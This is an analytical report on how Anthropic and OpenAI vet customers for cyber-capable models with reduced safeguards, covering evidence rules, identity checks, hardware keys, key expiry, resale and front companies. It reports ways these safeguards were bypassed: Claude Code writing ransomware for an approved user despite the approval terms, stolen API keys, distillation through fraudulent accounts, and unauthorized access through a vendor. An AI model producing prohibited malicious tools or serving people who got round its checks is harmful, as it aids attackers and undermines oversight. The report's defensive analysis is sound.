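Organisations attest to these controls, so Anthropic partly relies on their word. It can enforce some settings in its own software, but it can't see whether a customer ran a background check. Important organisations aren't exempt from security requirements. When Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in June, each had to meet strict requirements before joining, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure* (2026).

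### What Anthropic asks of red teams

Anthropic's evidence lists become demanding at Red Team Access, where customers get help with exploits. The list depends on the kind of applicant.

| Applicant | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| In-house red team | Proof of a security programme; the team's name, leader and approximate size; confirmation that someone with authority approves each test in advance; one proof of skill. Operators of critical infrastructure also need their sector registry listing |
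| Testing firm | One of: authority to assign numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws; full membership of FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams; a recent credit for a flaw in the catalogue; an accreditation such as CREST |
| Smaller testing firm with none of those | All of: business registration at least a year old; public information about its testing services; at least two testers with certificates in offensive security; a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months |
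| Government red team | The team's name, leader and approximate size; confirmation that someone with authority approves each test in advance; one proof of skill |

In-house and government teams can prove their skill with a certificate such as OSCP or GPEN, public work such as a conference talk, or a redacted report of an internal test. To show that their employer has a security programme, in-house teams can use the cybersecurity section of its annual report, a certificate or audit report under a recognised standard, or a paid bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year. Operators of critical infrastructure can also cite a legal security obligation in their sector.

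The in-house requirements are mostly meant to show that the company is real and takes security seriously. This is sensible, because a company with an audited security programme has a lot to lose if its staff misuse the model. Anthropic does not ask government teams for the same proof, presumably because it considers their being part of government sufficient, though many public bodies have poor security.

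The four kinds of proof a testing firm can offer aren't equally strong. An accreditation means that an outside body has assessed the firm, while a recent CVE credit may mean only that the firm found and reported one flaw. A patient impostor could earn a credit using Anthropic's own public model, since every customer can now use it to look for vulnerabilities.

A smaller firm has to supply more evidence, and each item slows down fraud. The registration rule forces an impostor to wait a year or buy a dormant company. Two certified testers are harder to invent because the issuer can confirm their names, but an impostor could use the names of real certificate holders. A reviewer would catch that by contacting the testers directly. An impostor could also fake client references if the reviewer uses the phone number on the application.

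Anthropic also tries to stop applicants from lending out their credentials. A company that relies on outside testers can't apply on their behalf, and customers in the upper two tiers can add only people from the team they named. Meeting the listed criteria does not guarantee approval. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in depth with the US government.

The three-tier programme is stricter on paper than the single level that came before it. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026), a security practitioner, describes being approved in April within a few days of registering, and thought the verification "wasn't exactly robust". Fast approval of one genuine applicant doesn't show that an impostor would have passed. More worryingly, Claude Code then wrote ransomware for Helton, although the approval email ruled it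 out. If the remaining safeguards fail, a mistaken approval lets someone do more than the tier is meant to allow.

### OpenAI's criteria and two outside frameworks

OpenAI describes the factors it considers but does not give applicants a comparable list of documents. It weighs identity and trust verification, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. It may also ask about an organisation's security capabilities and the defensive work it plans to do. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, companies complete an intake form, then go through a check that the business is genuine, followed by "internal eligibility and suitability checks". Applicants can't tell from these descriptions how much evidence is enough.

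This fits poorly with the clear criteria that OpenAI favoured in April, when OpenAI's Fouad Matin told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026). Two reviewers could easily disagree about whether someone will strengthen the ecosystem, because that is a judgement of social value and a fixed rule can't settle it as it can settle whether a passport is genuine.

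Vague criteria make it harder for impostors to know what to forge, but they also mean that more honest applicants fail because they leave out a document they could have supplied. Publishing the list of required evidence is better when the evidence is hard to fake even for someone who knows what the reviewer wants, such as an accreditation that the issuer can confirm.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would approve every verified government entity for Daybreak Blue, while access to Red would still require a request. Public bodies no longer have to argue their case for Blue, but the rule is mostly a check of identity. A small town's IT office may be genuine and still have nobody who can use the model well or secure the accounts.

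The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, bases its approach on where access would do the most good. Its *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* summarises the approach, in which developers rate defenders on their ability to use AI securely and their importance to cybersecurity or to society. Applicants must first meet a minimum standard: reasonable security, no history of malicious behaviour or major regulatory violations, a way to oversee how staff use the model, and a record of resolving security incidents.

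Among those who meet the standard, the framework gives priority to capable organisations that many others depend on, such as makers of operating systems, and to critical organisations with little expertise, such as many energy companies. Independent researchers, bug bounty hunters and universities come second. They are numerous and hard to oversee, so they would be among the first to lose access if models became much more dangerous. Some energy companies may be a high priority but have security too weak to meet the minimum standard. The framework proposes reaching many of these companies through the security firms that already serve them.

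Google DeepMind's safety paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), proposes separate policies for use cases and users. The use-case policy sets out which purposes justify access. Applicants would submit a statement of intended use, and reviewers would assess it much as universities review plans for dual-use research. The user policy would assess identity and trustworthiness with checks borrowed from banking, using government ID, lists of known terrorists, press reports and, for riskier customers, the names of everyone who owns the organisation. A developer could also look at an applicant's past queries, as a bank might look at past transactions.

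If a developer has separate policies for checking identity and reviewing use, it can turn down a project without treating the applicant as a suspect. When an approved customer starts a new project, the developer can review the new use without repeating the identity check.

### When a pool of applicants is worth admitting

Any check will admit some malicious applicants and refuse some legitimate ones. The following example is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented.

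Suppose 10,000 people apply, 50 of them are malicious, and a vetting check passes 90% of legitimate applicants and 20% of malicious ones. It admits 8,955 legitimate applicants and 10 malicious ones, and refuses 995 legitimate applicants. The malicious share falls from 0.5% of applicants to 0.11% of those admitted.

Whether 0.11% is low enough depends on what is at stake. Let B be the average benefit to society from giving one legitimate user access. Let H be the average marginal harm from giving access to one malicious user, meaning the harm beyond what that person could do with other available tools. If q is the malicious share of the admitted pool, each place in the pool brings an expected benefit of (1 − q) × B and an expected harm of q × H. The pool is worth admitting when the benefit is larger:

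(1 − q) × B > q × H

Solving for q gives the rule:

q < B / (B + H)

If a malicious user does 1,000 times as much harm as a legitimate user does good, H is 1,000B and the limit is 1/1,001, or about 0.10%. The pool in the example narrowly fails, because its legitimate users bring benefits of 8,955B and its ten malicious users do harm of 10,000B. If monitoring halves H, for instance by catching misuse partway through, the limit rises to 1/501, or about 0.20%, and the same pool passes.

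A developer could tighten the check instead. Suppose a stricter version passes 70% of legitimate applicants and 10% of malicious ones.

| Policy | Legitimate users admitted | Malicious users admitted | Legitimate applicants refused | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone | 9,950 | 50 | 0 | −40,050B |
| Original check | 8,955 | 10 | 995 | −1,045B |
| Original check, with monitoring that halves H | 8,955 | 10 | 995 | +3,955B |
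| Stricter check, no monitoring | 6,965 | 5 | 2,985 | +1,965B |

Both changes make the pool worth admitting, but the stricter check excludes three times as many legitimate people. Monitoring is the better choice here unless its financial cost and the loss of privacy together exceed 1,990B.

An average over the whole pool can hide a group with a much higher share of malicious users. Suppose 5,000 of the admitted users came through organisations, one of them malicious (0.02%), and 3,965 applied as individuals, nine of them malicious (0.23%). If H is 1,000B, the organisations pass easily and the individuals fail. Monitoring that halved H would still leave the individuals just over the limit. The developer could refuse all the individuals or offer them a tier in which a malicious user can do less harm, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with their defensive tiers.

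The limit depends only on the ratio of H to B. The spread of capable open-weight models lowers H because attackers have an alternative, but it also lowers B if defenders can use the same models. It therefore justifies looser vetting only if H falls by a larger proportion than B.

Nobody knows H well. Most malicious users might achieve very little while one causes a disaster, so estimating the average means guessing about rare events. If H were 10,000B, the limit would be about 0.01%, and none of the policies in the table would meet it. Benefits also overlap, because the second team to find a flaw adds less than the first. The rule is most useful for comparing policies and for showing which of its assumptions a decision depends on.

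### Wrongful refusals

In the original example, the check turns away 1,035 people, of whom 995 (96%) are legitimate. Most are legitimate because so few applicants are malicious, even though the check rejects malicious applicants at a much higher rate. A refusal is therefore poor evidence that someone is dangerous, and if a developer shared its refusals with others as warnings, most of the warnings would be false.

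In July 2026 Anthropic acknowledged it expected to decline some eligible applications by mistake. Refused applicants can apply again after seven days. Anthropic recommends this mainly to people whose situation has changed or who have stronger evidence.

OpenAI gives individuals it refuses less recourse. Some can attempt the identity check again, but OpenAI says its support staff can't override a decision or explain the checks behind it. In one case, OpenAI corrected a technical fault in its verification process, then removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts, apologised, and asked their owners to apply again, with no guarantee of success.

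Letting refused applicants try again also lets in more impostors. Suppose that everyone the original check refuses tries twice more, and that each attempt has the same chance of success as the first. Nearly all the legitimate applicants get in, but so do about 24 of the 50 malicious ones. They would make up roughly 0.24% of the admitted pool, which is over the limit even with monitoring. Real attempts aren't independent, however. An honest firm without an accreditation will fail for the same reason every time unless the developer accepts other evidence, while a fraudster can use each refusal to improve the forgery.

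A second chance works better if it asks for different evidence. A developer could tell applicants which of the five questions they failed to answer, and what other evidence it would accept, without revealing how it detects forged documents. Telling a firm "We could not confirm that you have permission to test client systems" would help an honest applicant find the right contract, but would tell a fraudster little beyond what the published requirements already reveal. A different reviewer could then assess the new evidence, so that one person's mistake doesn't decide the case twice.

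### Individuals, small organisations and poorer countries

Requiring credentials favours people who already have money and standing. Audits, accreditations and exams take fees and staff time, and a requirement to have been registered for a year rules out newer firms. Individuals normally can't apply for the offensive tiers, however good they are. Even for Daybreak Blue, OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan and a physical security key, which take up a larger share of a low-paid researcher's income. OpenAI also doesn't offer Daybreak Blue in every region.

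A similar problem arises in biology, where Marshall and colleagues propose a scheme that would require verified scientists to have institutional oversight. They note that other fields already verify users by institutional affiliation, but that nobody has deployed this systematically for AI biosecurity. Such a system would suit a university virologist but exclude an equally capable scientist who is between jobs.

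Some of this preference reflects real differences in risk. An established firm has clients and a reputation to lose, and its staff can notice when a colleague misbehaves. A credential also works partly because it is expensive for impostors to get. But one approval for a large firm can cover dozens of people, any of whom could misuse the model or have a login stolen. The admission rule also considers benefit. A volunteer who maintains software that thousands of companies use may do far more good with the model than an average corporate tester, so a developer can justify accepting a somewhat higher risk for such volunteers.

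Evidence that honest applicants can easily provide would help. An open-source maintainer has years of public code changes, and a bug hunter has reports that companies accepted and paid for. The past queries that Google DeepMind's paper mentions could help someone with no certificates but a long record of harmless security work on the developer's own service. But new users have no history on the service, and under zero data retention the developer keeps no prompts to review. Patient attackers can also build a good record. The contributor behind the XZ Utils backdoor, which came to light in 2024, had spent about two years earning the trust of the project's maintainer.

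The companies have mainly responded by subsidising access. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support, prioritising essential services, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. One pilot trains public bodies and water utilities through MS-ISAC, which shares threat information with thousands of public-sector members. At least for defensive work, helping people who lack skill is better than refusing them access.

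A subsidy lowers the price of access but doesn't help applicants prove that they qualify. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* warns that expressing interest guarantees neither eligibility nor model access. The DropTimes, an open-source news site, pointed out in *OpenAI Includes Open-Source Maintainers in $1 Billion Daybreak Access Commitment* that eligibility for independent projects was still undefined. Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers secure their software, and is starting with a small number of larger grants. Under that scheme, a maintainer who isn't already working with such an organisation gets help only if one chooses their project.

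Small organisations can also get help through an approved intermediary. OpenAI said in August that too many defenders still lacked access to frontier models, and named partners including Accenture, IBM, KPMG and NCC Group. A water utility can hire one of these firms without being vetted itself. But a small testing company may have to bid against a large rival that has better tools.

Applicants in poorer countries have the fewest alternatives. OpenAI's subsidies start in the United States and will extend to partner countries later, and a utility elsewhere may not be able to afford a large consultancy. Developers could accept local certificates and registries, but their reviewers would have to learn which ones are reliable. Developers could also let an approved organisation vouch for a researcher it has worked with. The organisation would have a reason to be careful, because it would risk losing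 its own access if the researcher turned out to be malicious. But vouching wouldn't help a researcher who doesn't yet know anyone inside the programme.

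## Verifying identity and securing approved accounts

A developer has to confirm that an applicant is who they claim to be, and then keep everyone else out of the account it approves. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, an identity check links a real person to an account when they apply, while a strong sign-in method protects the account at each later login. The identity check does little good if a thief can later log in to the approved account.

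### What each check establishes

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Government photo ID with a live selfie | A living person matches the photo on a document that looks genuine | What the person plans to do, and who will use the account later |
| Business registration | A company with that name, address and number exists | Whether the applicant works there, and whether the company does any real business |
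| Account on the company's email domain | The applicant controls a mailbox at that domain | Whether the company knows about the application |
| Proof of control over a cloud account | The applicant has administrator rights over the account that will use the model | Whether an intruder has taken over that account |
| Link to a public registry | An outside body lists someone under that name | Whether the applicant is the person or firm on the list |

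Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires an original, physical document. Photocopies, screenshots, digital IDs and employee badges don't count, and applicants may have to take a live selfie with their phone. These rules stop someone who has only bought a scan of a stranger's passport, but not a fraudster who pays a passport's owner to complete the check. Persona Identities, a verification company, runs the checks for Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI also considers other signals, such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update.

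The business checks work best in combination. Company registration numbers are often public, so an impostor can copy one from a real firm. Anthropic therefore checks the applicant's ID, tells organisations to use an account on their own email domain if they have one, and accepts applications only from an owner or administrator of the organisation's account. Meeting all these conditions in another company's name would be hard, but someone who founds a sham company can easily meet them because they control its registration, email and accounts.

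Customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft must also link their cloud account. They enter its number, then complete a setup step in the account that requires administrator rights. Without this step, an applicant could link someone else's account by entering its number. After approval, Anthropic lets customers link more cloud accounts without a new application, so the reduced safeguards can apply to accounts the original reviewer never considered.

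### Why a known identity doesn't show intent

Identity checks establish who someone is and make that person traceable, but they don't show what the person intends to do. Wybitul expects basic ID checks, which cost under $2 per user, mainly to deter misuse and give investigators a trail after an incident. Deterrence works on people who fear arrest or have a career to lose, but much less well on hackers employed by a government or criminals in countries that won't extradite them.

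Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker linked to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. The attacker claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had also broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, this person could have passed an ID check under their real name and shown genuine payments for security research, and neither would have revealed the extortion.

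A verified name still makes it harder for someone the developer has removed to return as a new customer, and it gives the police a starting point for an investigation. It also lets the developer hold one person responsible for an account, if only that person can use it.

### Tying access to the approved person

A passkey replaces a password with a secret that the user's device holds. When the user signs in, the website sends a new challenge, and the device uses the secret to sign it without revealing the secret. The device does this only for the website where the user registered the passkey, so a fake login page gets nothing it can reuse. Many passkeys sync between devices through a password manager, so a thief who takes over the manager can get them. A hardware key avoids this by keeping the secret on a physical object that can't export it.

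OpenAI announced that individual members of its cybersecurity programme would need a hardware-backed passkey from 1 September 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI now lets you lock your ChatGPT account with a hardware key* had reported an earlier deadline of 1 June for turning on Advanced Account Security, the setting that replaces passwords with passkeys. On a later help page, OpenAI gave existing users until 1 October to meet the full requirements, including the hardware key. Organisations go through separate onboarding.

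Advanced Account Security also disables account recovery by email or text message, which blocks a common way of stealing accounts. OpenAI's support staff can't reset the password or remove the setting, so an impostor gains nothing by persuading them. However, someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account for good. OpenAI requires two sign-in methods, but only one has to be a hardware key. If the other is a synced passkey, a thief who gets hold of it may be able to sign in without the hardware key.

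Requiring hardware keys also discourages or prevents some people from applying. OpenAI's partner Yubico sells a pair for $68, less than half the retail price, according to The Next Web. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* warns that the keys could hinder equal access to the strongest models and may be hard for people with limited dexterity or vision to use.

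Even a perfect login check doesn't protect the session token, which the browser stores so that the user doesn't have to log in again for every request. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026) reports that data stolen from infected computers includes AI session tokens and API keys, which can let a thief bypass the login. OpenAI shortens sessions for accounts with Advanced Account Security and alerts users to logins. Neither measure keeps malware off the computer, which is the reason for requiring managed devices, where the employer controls what staff install. Of Anthropic's tiers, only the highest specifies malware protection.

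Limits on network addresses help when a thief already has a credential. OpenAI requires customers who use GPT‑6 Cyber through the API to send requests from an address on an approved list, so a stolen key won't work from the thief's own connection, though an intruder inside the customer's network can still use it. Anthropic's limits on outgoing traffic instead help to contain an intruder or a runaway AI agent, but they don't stop someone from using a stolen key elsewhere.

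Anthropic's user caps reduce the chance of a stolen login. Suppose, for illustration, that each user has a 1% chance per year of losing control of their login, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n users does so in a year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 22% for the 25 users allowed under Specialized Access and 53% for the 75 allowed under Red Team Access. With 1,000 users, a theft is almost certain.

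Leaving access off by default reduces the number of credentials worth stealing. On most products, an Anthropic customer's administrator has to assign the reduced safeguards to particular roles or workspaces, and can't assign them to the default workspace. A key from a workspace without them is no more useful to a thief than one from an ordinary account. Individual and Team plans lack this protection, because access turns on automatically when Anthropic approves them. OpenAI's API also requires the customer to select Daybreak in the request. This prevents accidental use, but a thief with a key from an approved project can select it too.

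### How long a stolen key works

Programs can't tap a hardware key, so they usually sign in with an API key, which works for anyone who has it. Until 15 December 2026, Anthropic's developer platform accepts API keys for Defense Access only if they expire within seven days.

A stolen key works until it expires, seven days after its creation, so a thief can use it for at most seven days. If theft is equally likely at any point in the key's life, the thief has 3.5 days on average. The average is longer if keys tend to leak soon after their creation, for instance because someone publishes code containing a new key. These figures assume that the thief steals only one key, but an intruder who is still inside the customer's systems can also take the replacement.

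In a case from Anthropic's September report, attackers used one stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. If the key had expired after seven days, they could have used it for a week at most. The attackers had obtained keys from software vendors that served the victim, so the victim's sign-in rules would not have stopped them. Restricting the key to a list of allowed network addresses could have blocked them from the start.

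A few days is still a long time for an automated attack. Sugue (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, and the Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day on companies' AI accounts. At Mythos 5's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, $100,000 would buy about two billion tokens.

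Anthropic is therefore moving away from such keys. From 15 December, Defense Access will no longer allow them, and customers on the developer platform already have to turn them off for the two upper tiers. Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity through the system it runs on and receives a temporary credential. A thief who stole a one-hour credential could use it for 30 minutes on average. But a thief who controlled the program could still request new credentials, so customers have to protect the machines that run their software instead of protecting keys.

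### Passing access on

Identity checks cover the account holder, so they lose most of their value if the holder lets strangers use the account. Both companies therefore limit ordinary approval to internal use and have separate arrangements for firms that want to serve customers.

| Situation | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff protect their own organisation | Ordinary approval covers it | Ordinary approval covers it |
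| A security firm works for clients | Separate approval as a managed service | Managed-services route in the partner programme |
| A product uses the model for a set defensive task | Separate approval as a constrained product, with Defense Access and data retention | Product-integration route in the partner programme |
| Outside customers prompt the model themselves | Not yet accepting applications | Forbidden under ordinary approval; partner products must keep to bounded workflows |
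| A customer resells or relays access | Grounds for removal | Forbidden |

In a managed service, the security firm's own staff prompt the model, so a vetted person is always between the client and the model. In a constrained product, software fills that role, so safety depends on how well the product prevents customers from steering the model. That may be why Anthropic accepts constrained products only for defensive work and requires data retention for them.

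Anthropic asks firms that apply for external use to name a security contact and a company officer who signs off on the service or product. It aims to decide in about a week. OpenAI is more selective. Firms submit a form to the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, OpenAI contacts those whose plans fit, and its engineers then help build and validate the service. It doesn't promise applicants access or a timetable. This process should let OpenAI examine the product itself more closely, but it can't handle as many small firms.

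The companies also differ on ordinary penetration testing for clients. Anthropic requires the separate external-use approval for it. OpenAI lets customers test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, but restricts Daybreak to internal use, so a testing firm could read OpenAI's rules as either allowing or forbidding client work.

Anthropic and OpenAI allow some intermediaries. Customers of outside platforms that run on Claude can get Defense or Red Team Access there, but they have to link their account and apply to Anthropic themselves, so Anthropic knows who writes the prompts. ITPro reported that under OpenAI's partner programme, only the partner has direct access to the model, so OpenAI knows which firm employs the people writing the prompts. When access goes through a reseller, the developer knows neither the user nor their employer.

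### Front companies, false accounts and borrowed access

Some sellers of commercial penetration-testing software also vet buyers, and at least one criminal group has got around the checks. According to chat logs leaked in 2022, the Conti ransomware group paid a legitimate company to buy a licence for Cobalt Strike, a testing tool whose maker screens its customers. Checking the company's registration wouldn't have exposed this, because the company was real. Criminals have also set up sham companies. US prosecutors said in 2018 that the FIN7 hacking group had used a fake security firm, Combi Security, to appear legitimate and recruit staff.

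A software maker has little power over who uses its product once a middleman has handed over a copy that runs on the buyer's own computer. The developer of a hosted model has more control, because a customer who passes on access has to share a login or relay the requests. Limiting an account to named users, managed devices and approved network addresses makes sharing difficult, and the developer can examine relayed traffic. A sham firm that does its own hacking is harder to stop, because its staff, devices and addresses all match its application. To catch such a firm, the developer depends on evidence of past clients and on monitoring.

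Public models have had problems with false accounts on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, three Chinese AI companies, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many accounts may have looked unremarkable. Anthropic later attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic soon moved to another pool.

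Photo ID with a live selfie would have mattered most here, because a fraudster who can fake one identity may struggle to fake thousands. At Wybitul's figure of under $2 per check, checking 24,000 accounts would have cost less than $48,000. But some operators who supply this kind of access use keys stolen from real customers, and ID checks don't stop them. By September, Anthropic hadn't seen distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. Vetting may have prevented them, or copiers may have gone to the public models because they were easier to reach.

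Anthropic also found an account that a reseller was using to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them used Opus 5 to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifiers didn't block the work, which aimed to weaken a virus and could have had legitimate uses. An ID check at sign-up could have identified the reseller but not the person asking about viruses. A ban on resale would have helped only if controls tied each login to a named person and device. Partly because of such cases, Anthropic concluded that trusted-user programmes are "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities".

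The restricted models have had at least one reported breach. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had reached Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, and had used it regularly in the two weeks since. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's environment, and said it had no evidence that the access had spread further. The demonstration is strong evidence that outsiders were using the model, but Anthropic did not confirm this in its statement.

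Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays Bloomberg's account that one member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic, which helped the group gain access to the model. The members reportedly hadn't used it for cyberattacks. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access and said a leak "was bound to happen". He also took the leak as a sign that China already had the model, but the article gives no evidence for this.

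Better vetting of customers would probably not have prevented this breach, which reportedly came through a vendor. If the press account is right, the most useful control would have been to block access for everyone in the vendor's environment except named people who needed it. A list of allowed addresses might also have kept out members who connected from elsewhere. Developers need to apply the same rules to their own staff and contractors as to customers, because an insider can bypass the application process.

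### The privacy objection

When Anthropic began asking some Claude users for ID in April 2026, some people worried that the company would keep their data and use it for other purposes, TechRadar reported. Applicants for vetted access have more reason to worry, because the check links their legal names to their questions about malware or pathogens. A list of approved security researchers would also help criminals choose whose logins to steal.

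Anthropic says Persona collects and holds the ID images and selfies. Anthropic can view the records on Persona's platform when necessary, such as to review an appeal, but doesn't copy or store the images. It says it collects as little data as it needs, doesn't train models on the data and doesn't share it for marketing. Its contracts limit Persona to verification and fraud prevention. Anthropic makes an exception for valid legal demands.

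This answers the worry that Anthropic will find other uses for a passport photo. It does less to address the worry about theft, because the images still exist and Persona holds them for both Anthropic's and OpenAI's customers. The exception for legal demands could also let a government find out who has verified their identity. A researcher who works under a pseudonym because their own government is hostile may reasonably decide not to apply.

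The promises about ID images also don't cover the prompts that a customer sends after approval. Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and analysis tools that let a developer study how people use a model without reading individual conversations. A developer could also have the verification company confirm that an applicant is a real and unique person without passing on their name. The developer could then stop a banned user from returning under the same identity, but could no longer check the name against registries, certificates and employers, as the programmes now do. For investigators to trace a serious attack, the verification company would still have to keep the name, which could leak.

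## Whether a customer's spending should count

A paying customer leaves a billing name, a payment record and often a signed contract, which a reviewer could use to judge an application. Unlike a photo ID, however, spending earns the developer money, so a large contract gives it a reason to approve the customer even if the rest of the application is weak.

### Four ways money can enter vetting

A developer can require a paid plan to apply, offer its upper tiers only on business products, set a minimum spend, or check large customers less carefully. The published rules of Anthropic and OpenAI include the paid-plan requirement and the business-only tiers, but no minimum spend or less careful checks for large customers.

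| Role of money | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Paid plan needed to apply | Yes; the free plan doesn't qualify | Yes, for individuals |
| Upper tiers only on business products | Yes; Enterprise and API customers | Yes; approved business and enterprise organisations |
| Minimum spend | None published | None published; a purchase alone doesn't guarantee access |
| Lighter checks for large contracts | None published; a former employee alleged something similar | None published |

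The paid-plan condition is a low barrier. Someone who uses Claude through a cloud company can open an Anthropic account for free, but can't apply until they link the cloud account or buy credits. Either step ties the applicant to a billing record.

Anthropic has a security reason to restrict its upper tiers to Enterprise and API customers, because their administrators can give access to just one role or workspace. The rule needn't cost customers much, since an organisation can open an API account by setting up billing. A rule like this becomes a spending threshold only if the cheapest eligible product costs more than a small firm can afford.

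OpenAI tells customers that neither a purchase nor a commercial agreement by itself guarantees access to Daybreak. A large contract could still help a borderline applicant. OpenAI considers how much an applicant could strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, and a reviewer might easily assume that a big customer would do more.

Large customers may also get more help with their applications. OpenAI suggests that organisations take questions about data retention or setup to their OpenAI contact. An account manager can probably tell a company which document its application is missing, while an independent researcher has to guess.

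### The allegation about large contracts

In July 2026 Adi Baradwaj, a former Anthropic employee, alleged that the company lowered safeguards for customers whose contracts committed them to spending large amounts. Anthropic's published rules contain no such exception, but they don't show how staff treated a particular customer.

Many of the companies that Anthropic approved early are very large, so an employee could see fewer safeguards on the biggest accounts even if money did not influence the decisions. The allegation would be serious if a smaller customer with the same evidence and intended use would have been turned down. To find out, an investigator would need the applications, the reviewers' reasons and a record of who changed the safeguards on each account.

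Anthropic's public instructions mention committed contracts only in the steps that follow vetting. Customers who want to use Mythos through a cloud company get access about five business days after approval. Those with a committed contract first complete a short form from their account team and accept a private offer in the cloud company's marketplace. The instructions include no way for these customers to skip the review.

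A customer's spending could also lead to weaker monitoring after admission. Anthropic requires data retention in its cybersecurity programme, but organisations that already have a retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can use the programme for internal work without data retention. If large contracts made such exemptions easier to get, big customers would face less monitoring than smaller ones that had passed the same application.

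Anthropic has disclosed a different gap in its safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the company's biological weapons classifiers were off for contractors' exchanges with its models for 11 months. The contractors worked for Anthropic, so the episode doesn't support the claim about paying customers. But it shows that a whole class of accounts can go without a safeguard for a long time, which is a reason to record every exception.

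These decisions are made under commercial pressure. In *Anthropic's Last Brake Disconnects*, andreisavine reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke on a podcast in February 2026 of "an incredible amount of commercial pressure". He was talking about the company as a whole, and the remark is not evidence that anyone waived a check.

### What spending tells a reviewer

One argument for counting spending is that customers who spend a lot are easier to trace. A company that signs a large contract usually gives its legal name, a billing address and the name of someone with authority to sign, and it often pays from an account at a bank that has already checked its identity. These details can help investigators after an attack.

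Most of that trace comes from the paperwork and the bank account, so a developer could get much of it from a customer who spends little. A one-dollar transfer from an account in the applicant's name would link them to a bank as well as a million-dollar one.

Card payments are weaker evidence. In its August misuse report, Anthropic (2025) described services that create synthetic identities and an AI-powered store for stolen card data. A fraudster with a synthetic identity and a stolen card could pay for a subscription and leave records that misidentify them.

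A payment history may also belong to someone other than the person using the account. OODA Loop's *Hackers are stealing Claude tokens from subscribers* describes a customer named De Swardt, who paid $200 a month. De Swardt told TechCrunch that use of the account's allowance rose from 45% to 55% while he was doing no work and no scheduled tasks were running. Anthropic agreed that something was wrong, suspended the account and refunded part of the subscription. If a developer had trusted the account because of De Swardt's payments, a thief using it would have benefited from that trust.

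Another argument is that big customers have more to lose. An established company could face lawsuits and lose clients if its staff misused a model. But how much a company has to lose depends on its assets and reputation, and spending is only a rough sign of either. A front company can spend a government's money and own almost nothing a court could seize. A rogue employee of a real company risks a job and perhaps prison, but most of the assets at stake belong to the employer.

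The third argument is that customers who spend more cover the cost of their review sooner. Suppose a careful review costs $300 in staff time. A customer who pays $20 a month takes 15 months to cover that, while one who spends $50,000 a year takes a little over two days. A developer with few reviewers may therefore prefer to start with the larger customer.

Considering a customer's spending is a reasonable way to budget for reviews, but revenue is a poor measure of how much good a customer will do. When a volunteer fixes a security flaw, much of the benefit goes to the software's users, who don't pay the AI developer for it. The harm from a malicious customer also falls mainly on outsiders. An AI developer that looks only at its own income will therefore undervalue volunteers and take too much risk with big customers. It could instead charge a review fee, waived for applicants who can't pay,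 to cover the cost of reviews without treating revenue as a sign of trustworthiness.

A committed-spend contract can indicate how much computing a customer expects to need. *Optimal Pricing of Cloud Services* (2025) models a buyer who has only a rough idea of its future needs. In the model, the seller does best by offering buyers who expect to need more a discount in return for a larger fixed payment. A committed-spend contract is one way to do this.

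The seller can therefore infer from the size of the commitment how much the buyer expects to use the service, but not what the buyer will use it for. A criminal group that plans to attack thousands of companies would also expect heavy use.

A spending commitment can also make it harder for the developer to act on bad news about a customer. If a customer has promised $5 million and loses vetted access after two months, the developer may lose most of the money. A contract can reduce this problem by keeping the commitment in force, so that the customer spends the rest on models with ordinary safeguards. This wouldn't work for customers who have to leave the service entirely.

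Criminals and governments can often pay for access, as the Conti ransomware group did for Cobalt Strike. Attackers who expect to profit can treat a spending threshold as a business expense, but volunteers who fix software for free can't. Anthropic acknowledges that volunteers and nonprofit foundations maintain many widely used open-source programs and may lack the resources to defend them fully.

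### A spending rule in the worked example

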